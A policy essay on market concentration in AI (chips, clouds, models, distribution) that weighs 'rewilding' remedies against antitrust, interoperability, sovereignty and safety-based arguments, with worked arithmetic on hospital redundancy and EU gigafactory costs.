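Nvidia's position in chips is hard to challenge, partly because so much AI software is written for its products. Google and Amazon design their own chips, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes both theirs and Nvidia's. A buyer who switches suppliers may therefore still depend on the same factories, a chokepoint like the Baltimore tunnel. China is building the main alternative. *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, December 2026) reported that Huawei's chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models. But Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026)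 estimated that the Horinger data center, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest.

Nvidia can refuse to sell a chip, but it can't easily disable one already running in someone's data center. A cloud company can cut off a customer within hours. By Berjon's third question, the cloud is therefore the more dangerous chokepoint from day to day, while access to new chips determines who can expand.

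Entering the cloud market at this scale also takes enormous sums. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had capital spending plans for the year that add up to as much as $740 billion, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) that these four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, although this includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. Berjon's claim that European firms can match the Americans is plausible for storing files and running websites, but much harder to believe for the largest AI data centers.

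AI Now Institute's *Too Big to Fail* describes this expense as partly a choice, because the companies bet on the most capital-intensive way of building models. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 matched leading American models at a much smaller scale. That could have weakened the advantage of owning the most compute, but the big companies kept spending. Rich newcomers can still enter the market. In Epoch AI's comparison, the world's largest data center belongs to SpaceX, which is not one of the three companies in Berjon's column. This does little for rewilding, since SpaceX is run by the man Farrell had already complained about for owning 90 percent of the satellites overhead.

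Foundation models, the large models on which companies build many different products, fit the diagnosis badly, because their makers compete harder than a monopolist usually has to. Artificial Analysis (October 2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, put a Google model at the top of its index. Three weeks later, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, it ranked another new Google model third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

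There are also good models with open weights, which no single company can switch off. Mistral, a French company, released the weights of a trillion-parameter model in October, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (The Next Web, October 2026). Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on December 1. Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, compared with 85 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost, according to *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, beat Ergo on two other tests. American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash have adopted Chinese models, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026).

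Models are therefore fairly easy to replace, and a business that switches doesn't lose touch with friends, as a person leaving a social network might. That supports Berjon's view that AI is less strategic than people think, at least if "AI" means the models. But model developers still depend on their suppliers. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, which rents computing capacity from them.

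Distribution to users only partly fits Farrell and Berjon's argument. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), and PPC Land put Google's Gemini app at over a billion monthly users in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (October 2026). This resembles the duopolies in the essay, but OpenAI reached that size without owning a phone operating system, a search engine or a popular browser, so those chokepoints didn't keep it out. Google is closer to what Farrell and Berjon fear, because it can put Gemini in front of people who already use its search engine, phones and browser.

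### A hospital with three models

Hospitals have already suffered from hidden dependence on one supplier. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Farrell, who uses the crash as an example of monoculture, said it brought down half the planet's critical infrastructure. Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected machines, less than 1 percent of those running Windows, but hospitals and airlines relied on many of them.

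Suppose a hospital wants to avoid this when it uses AI, so it buys three models from rival companies to summarize patients' records and check prescriptions. All three run on the same make of chip and in one cloud region, a group of data centers in the same area.

| What goes wrong | Do three models help? |
|---|---|
| One company withdraws its model, raises the price or releases a bad update | Yes. Staff can use the other two. |
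| One model gets a dose wrong | Yes, if someone compares the answers. |
| All three models learned the same mistake from the same medical texts | No. Their agreement makes the mistake look right. |
| The cloud region loses power | No. All three stop. |
| The chips' control software has a security flaw | No. Attackers could reach all three. |
| New chips run short | No. All three may become slower or more expensive. |
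| A foreign government orders the cloud company to cut the hospital off | No. All three stop. |

Suppose each model is down for 20 hours a year because of its own faults, and the cloud region they share is down for 5. With one model, the hospital loses service for about 25 hours a year. With three rival models it loses about 5, nearly all of it from the region, because faults in the separate models almost never coincide. A fourth model in the same region would reduce the loss by less than a second a year. Moving one of the three to another company's cloud with the same downtime would cut the loss to under a minute, as long as the two clouds fail independently.

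A second cloud wouldn't protect the hospital from a flaw in the chips if both clouds used the same make. Running an open-weight model on its own server would protect the hospital from a regional outage or a foreign order, and that server could use different chips. The model would probably be weaker, and somebody at the hospital would have to maintain it.

### Carrying the remedies over

Farrell and Berjon devised their remedies mainly for search, browsers and social media. They propose structural separation, but using it to split cloud companies from model companies is an inference. A law could bar any firm that rents out AI computing above a certain size from owning or controlling a maker of foundation models. Google would have to give up either its cloud business or Gemini, and Amazon and Microsoft would have to sell their stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI. Cloud companies would then have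 less reason to favor one model maker over another when chips were scarce.

Separation would also reduce diversity, because Amazon could no longer publish models like Ergo, which give customers an alternative to the leading companies. The essay mentions a milder remedy, a non-discrimination rule. Applied to AI, it would require a cloud company to offer rival model makers the same chips, price and waiting time as its own researchers get.

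Farrell and Berjon also propose interoperability, though extending it to AI models is again an inference. It would give businesses a common format for requests, so that their software could send the same question to any model, and it would let individuals take their saved conversations, files and preferences to a rival assistant. This is easier than linking social networks, because nobody else has to move at the same time. But two models can react differently to the same instructions, so the hospital would have to retest its prescription checks after every switch. The conversations are also private, and a thief or a controlling partner could use an export button to copy them.

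The essay asks for publicly funded research but doesn't propose public compute. Berjon separately suggests that governments pay for infrastructure while private companies build products on it. A natural extension would be for a government to buy computing capacity and give universities, hospitals and small companies time on it. If it simply ordered Nvidia chips and put them in Amazon's data centers, it would be spending public money on the same chokepoints. It could instead reserve part of the budget for another make of chip and run some of the machines itself, though this would probably cost more and work less well at first.

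Farrell and Berjon propose using government purchasing to promote competition, and Berjon applies this to the cloud. For AI, it's reasonable to infer a rule that important systems must work with at least two models and on two clouds, and that bidders must disclose which data centers and chips they use. The rule should also count the cost of switching to another supplier. One of Farrell's hosts on the podcast described how a company like Palantir can charge a government a pound for its software, then ask for hundreds of millions a year later, when the data is hard to get out.

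Sovereignty and diversity can conflict in procurement. The Republican chairs of two US House committees want to bar Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work, The Record reported. A ban might make American agencies less dependent on China, but it would also remove some of the most capable models that an agency could run on its own machines.

Another of Berjon's proposals may suit AI better than any of these. He wants regulators to set duties for "user agents", the software that represents a person online, such as a browser, because nobody can use the internet without it. He doesn't include AI assistants, but an assistant that searches, shops and answers messages for someone is doing a browser's job with much more discretion. Regulators could require it to act in that person's interest, for instance by banning it from steering shoppers toward stores that pay its maker. This would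 address Farrell's fear about people dealing only with the company, even in a market with just two assistants. The rule would be hard to enforce, because a biased recommendation from an AI model can look the same as an unbiased one.

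## How rewilding compares with other plans for concentrated AI power

Most of Farrell and Berjon's remedies had advocates before 2024, and some of those advocates have since turned their attention to AI. Economists, security researchers and foreign-policy scholars have their own plans, several of which would leave the biggest companies in place.

### Antitrust after Khan and Kanter

Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter held that a dominant company is dangerous even when its prices are low. They revived an older view of antitrust law as a defense against private power. According to Farrell and Berjon, Kanter told a conference in Brussels that antitrust was about "freedom, liberty and opportunity" as well as prices. In January 2024 Khan's agency, the Federal Trade Commission, opened an inquiry into the cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic.

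The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, extended this case to AI in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. The institute thinks people should worry less about whether ChatGPT is useful than about OpenAI's power and its links to Microsoft. The report's chapter on the market explains why the owners of the big clouds gain whichever model wins. If chips are scarce, they control the supply. If models become more efficient, each answer costs them less to produce and people ask for more. Even CoreWeave, a newer cloud company, got most of its business from firms like Microsoft that it was trying to compete with.

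*Artificial Power* also says that AI often doesn't work, but newer models have made that claim hard to defend. The argument about cloud providers doesn't need it, since customers depend more on a supplier whose product works.

American antitrust enforcement has weakened considerably since then. Donald Trump revoked Biden's 2021 competition order in August 2025. A month later Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive distribution deals, including those for the Gemini assistant, and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals. But he let Google keep paying to be the default search engine, partly because ending the payments would hurt the browser makers and phone companies that receive them. Both sides appealed. *Artificial Power* had also counted the government's case against Meta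 as a win, but the government lost it at trial that November.

Like this camp, Farrell and Berjon distrust private power and favor break-ups. They also ask who would pay for the infrastructure afterward, and Mehta's ruling shows why that matters. They had proposed a levy on search engines for this problem, and a judge who could count on such a fund would have had one less reason to leave the payments alone. They differ from AI Now on what success would be. AI Now rejects the whole race to build giant models, so by its standard, ten companies competing would be little better than three.

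### Doctorow's right to break in

Cory Doctorow agrees that the biggest companies need breaking up, but doubts this will happen soon. In *Tech Monopolies and the Insufficient Necessity of Interoperability* (2021), he warned that without a mass movement behind them, politicians who attack one monopoly may be serving another. Telecom companies, for example, are happy to fund a campaign against Big Tech. He therefore looks for smaller victories that make bigger ones possible.

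Interoperability is one of the quicker remedies, and a right to reverse-engineer would be even quicker because newcomers wouldn't have to wait for a regulator to write a standard. The obstacles to reverse-engineering are mostly legal, such as the 1998 American law against breaking digital locks.

Interoperability also appeals to people who like the big platforms. *Antitrust Interoperability Remedies*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, recommends it because it can restore competition without disturbing the structures that make platforms attractive. Farrell and Berjon want to tear down some of those structures. They and Doctorow would treat interoperability as a first step, but a cautious judge could order it and do nothing further.

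The closest AI equivalent of Doctorow's tactic is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. The AI Now Institute notes that DeepSeek is widely believed to have done this with OpenAI's o1. Doctorow's reasoning seems to support a legal right to distill, which would keep any leader from staying far ahead for long. But distillation would not reduce concentration in chips, the most concentrated layer of AI, and developers would still need them. The distilled model might also lack the original's safeguards.

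Doctorow doubts that AI deserves the attention. In a Harvard talk reported in *Digital life doesn't have to be this way* (Larkin, 2026), he called it "the money-losingest thing the human race has ever done". He attributes the spending to how the stock market values technology companies. A mature company's shares sell for 10 to 20 times its yearly earnings, but technology shares sell for about twice that, so technology companies must keep promising to take over some other industry. Many of their best employees are paid partly in shares, so they need investors to believe the promise.

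If he is right, governments should worry more about search and phones than about AI, a position close to Berjon's. But a company can lose money for years on something that a billion people come to rely on.

### Brookings and the cost of going it alone

*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a Brookings report by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), starts from the point that almost no country can own the whole AI stack. The stack runs from minerals and electricity through chips and networks to models and skilled people, and its chokepoints lie in different countries. The EU uses about 20 percent of the world's microchips but makes 9 percent, mostly older kinds. A government that tries to do everything itself may end up with an expensive system that nobody wants to use. It may also use the system to control its own citizens.

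Their alternative is "managed interdependence". A government would map what it depends on at each layer and pick the weaknesses it can realistically fix. It would then spread its purchases over more suppliers and partners, and insist on technical standards that let it switch between them.

Tanner and colleagues want countries to manage their dependence on powerful suppliers, while Farrell and Berjon want the suppliers to have less power. If a small country buys from three American cloud companies, one order from Washington could still affect all three. In the United Arab Emirates, a local company called G42 owns the data centers in a partnership with Microsoft, but Microsoft runs the cloud services, which by Berjon's test gives it most of the power.

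Brookings discloses that its donors include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC. The point about chips is sound regardless of who funds it, but these companies would surely prefer governments to diversify their contracts rather than break up companies.

### The safety case for a few developers

In the last rival plan, some concentration is useful. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments should keep the most dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands, much as they guard the ingredients of nuclear weapons. Governments would track advanced chips and protect models' weights from theft. Inspectors can monitor a few laboratories much more closely than hundreds, though the plan includes no limit on the number of developers.

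A company that keeps its weights private can also watch for abuse, cut off a user and withdraw a faulty model, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, add that rivalry may tempt developers to skimp on safety research. The two economists generally favor competition but accept that society may have to give up some of it if AI becomes dangerous enough.

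Supporters of rewilding and of the safety case both want public authority over the companies, but they disagree about chokepoints. A government that wants to limit dangerous AI needs a chokepoint where it can apply the limit, and the supply of advanced chips is the obvious one. That supply would be much harder to control if Farrell and Berjon's program ever produced twenty independent chipmakers.

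The safety case in turn depends on a government able and willing to supervise a handful of very rich companies. Korinek and Vipra warn that whoever controlled the most advanced AI might gain unprecedented power. The last of Tony Benn's questions, "How do we get rid of you?", would then be very hard to answer.

### Weak law or expensive training

Farrell and Berjon blame concentration on lax enforcement, but Korinek and Vipra describe a cause that would persist even if enforcement were strict. Training a foundation model is expensive and serving each additional user costs little, so the company with the most users can have the lowest training cost per user.

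Suppose, using invented numbers, that training a model costs $10 billion a year and serving each user costs $20 a year. One company with a billion users spends $30 per user. Four companies with 250 million users each, all training their own models, spend $60 per user.

Spending on compute to train the leading AI systems also roughly tripled each year over the period that Korinek and Vipra cite. An industry that earns $60 billion a year above its running costs can support six companies that each spend $10 billion on training. If training costs then triple each year while those earnings double, the industry can support four companies the next year and only two the year after. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether costs or earnings will grow faster.

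They don't discuss break-ups, but their mechanism suggests which kinds would last. A court could split OpenAI into four companies and give each a copy of the current model at almost no cost, which was never possible with AT&T's wires. But each company would then have to pay to train its own next model, and some would probably fall behind or merge.

Separating cloud companies from model companies does not duplicate any training, so this objection hardly applies to it. Separation has other drawbacks, because a company that owns both layers can design chips to suit its models and avoids paying another firm's profit margin. The economics therefore favor the structural separation that Farrell and Berjon propose over simply adding more model makers.

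So far, AI has been more competitive than the mechanism implies. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had built models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

But Korinek and Vipra describe another way one laboratory could still pull far ahead of the others. A laboratory with a better model can use it to build the next one faster. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research.

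Another explanation for concentrated power falls between weak law and scale. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argue that rivals can usually learn how a new technology works but can't easily get what they need to sell it. In AI, that includes compute, private data and systems for serving millions of users. Governments could split up these assets or make their owners share them, though the owners would fight it. Azoulay and colleagues place some hope in a "rogue" giant that gives models away to hurt its competitors. Meta was their example, and Amazon's release of Ergo may be another, but a company can stop giving models away when its strategy changes.

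If a rule gave every model maker the same access to compute and new laboratories then flourished, that would suggest that control of the clouds had been the main problem. If only two or three companies still survived, the main problem was probably scale, and governments would do better to regulate them like utilities than to keep splitting them up. Mehta's order will provide a smaller test in search, where rivals will get some of Google's data but none of its money.

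### When one failure is enough

Diversity usually protects customers against outages. Misuse works the other way around, because a terrorist needs only one model that will help.

Diversity among AI developers protects a hospital from losing its AI, but it would also make it more likely that some developer releases a model that enables a catastrophe. If each developer has a 1 percent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 5 percent with five independent developers and about 39 percent with fifty.

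Having many developers doesn't guarantee independent failures. Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 models for *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This weakens the argument for buying from rival companies, but does little to support relying on a single one.

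The best recent evidence on misuse comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. On November 24, 2026, it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Some attackers used cheap open models, and others bought illicitly resold access to models. Restricting open weights would not prevent attacks that use resold access. The agency also said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

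This supports a modest version of the safety case for concentrating control of AI. Open models have made ordinary crime easier, but the attacks the agency described are much less serious than the catastrophe that would justify limiting control to a few organizations. A more capable open model could change that, and by then it would be too late to withdraw the model because its weights would be on thousands of computers.

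In their report of the same month, the House chairs object mainly to depending on China, so the report is weaker evidence on misuse than it may seem. According to The Record, they called American companies' growing use of Chinese models a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. But they also want the United States to build up its own open models, which a criminal could download just as easily.

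To settle the question, investigators would have to record which model attackers used in serious incidents, and whether a closed model would have blocked the request. Someone would then have to compare the damage from those incidents with the damage from shared failures, such as a flaw that reached every customer of one cloud provider. Open models might prove safe below some level of ability and too dangerous above it. In that case, a government could allow many suppliers of ordinary models while keeping the weights of the strongest models private.

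### Europe's gigafactories

The EU is about to test whether public money can diversify AI. It plans to support "gigafactories", which are data centers for training the largest models, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. On July 30, 2026, the European Commission invited bids for up to seven, due by November 12. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, put the total cost at about €30 billion, a third of it public. Only about €1 billion of that public money had been committed. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) describes a plan for the port of Sines, backed by up to €200 million of Portuguese public money for computing time and a matching sum from the EU's supercomputing body.

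Supporters can argue that European startups would have somewhere to train models without renting from Amazon or Microsoft. If European companies ran the sites, an American president would also find it harder to cut off their customers.

Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou (2026), in *The AI Gigafactory*, doubt the EU's plan. The law caps the EU's share of construction costs at 17 percent, and the host country matches that share. Private partners pay the remaining two-thirds and all the running costs, so they get most of the computing time. The chips will come almost entirely from foreign companies, and those bought early may be out of date before the sites open, which will probably be in 2028 at the earliest. Experts at a workshop that Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou organized also saw little demand from European industry and feared that Europe would be subsidizing the companies it wants to depend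 on less.

Rough arithmetic supports their point about the chips. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) cites the Commission's estimate that each site would cost at least €4–5 billion. At €4.5 billion, the public share would be about €1.5 billion. Assuming a chip costs €30,000, 100,000 of them would cost €3 billion, so the chip suppliers would receive about twice what the public put in.

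The gigafactories would therefore probably diversify who runs Europe's data centers but do little to diversify the supply of chips. Tanner and colleagues could accept that as a sensible compromise, since Europe can't make such chips soon. By the logic of rewilding, it would be only a partial success unless part of the chip order went to a second supplier. Outsiders could judge the result if the sites published who supplied their chips and who used their computing time. A harder test would be whether the sites could keep running for a year after the United States stopped sending chips and software updates.

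### What the forest predicts

The ecological comparison is worth making only if it predicts something that ordinary competition policy doesn't. Its warning about shared dependencies comes close. A competition authority might be content with three cloud providers that compete for customers, even if one factory makes all their chips. But engineers have long looked for single points of failure without drawing on ecology, and Farrell and Berjon took their example of the Baltimore fire from an engineer.

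Ecologists don't assume that more diversity always makes an ecosystem more resilient. In *Will a Large Complex System Be Stable?* (1972), Robert May modeled ecosystems in which species affect one another at random. He found that such a system almost always recovers from a small disturbance if σ√(SC) is less than 1, and almost never does if it is greater, where S is the number of species, C is the fraction of possible links between species that exist, and σ is the typical strength of a link.

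With 50 species, a fifth of the possible links and a strength of 0.3, the result is 0.95, so the system is stable. Doubling either the number of species or the fraction of links raises the result to 1.34, which makes the system unstable.

Real ecosystems aren't random, and David Tilman and John Downing found in *Biodiversity and Stability in Grasslands* (1994) that Minnesota plots with more species withstood a drought better. But May's result is a reason for caution about Farrell's corridors. Connecting more services may help people leave a bad one, but it may also help a security flaw spread, much as Gus Hosein feared.

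Just as the first spruce in the German forests lived off the old forest's soil, AI companies trained their early models on decades of human writing. Farrell fears that chatbots are taking away the income that paid for that writing. If she is right, later models will have less new writing to learn from even in a market with low prices and many rivals, which a competition authority would be unlikely to predict. Publishers have already begun to restrict access to their work. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79 percent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software.

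Models have kept improving so far, partly because companies now train them on text that other models produce. That works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but no model can work out how a town council voted last night unless somebody was there to report it. If the comparison with a second crop is right, models should keep getting better at mathematics while their answers about local affairs get worse, first in the towns that have lost their newspapers.
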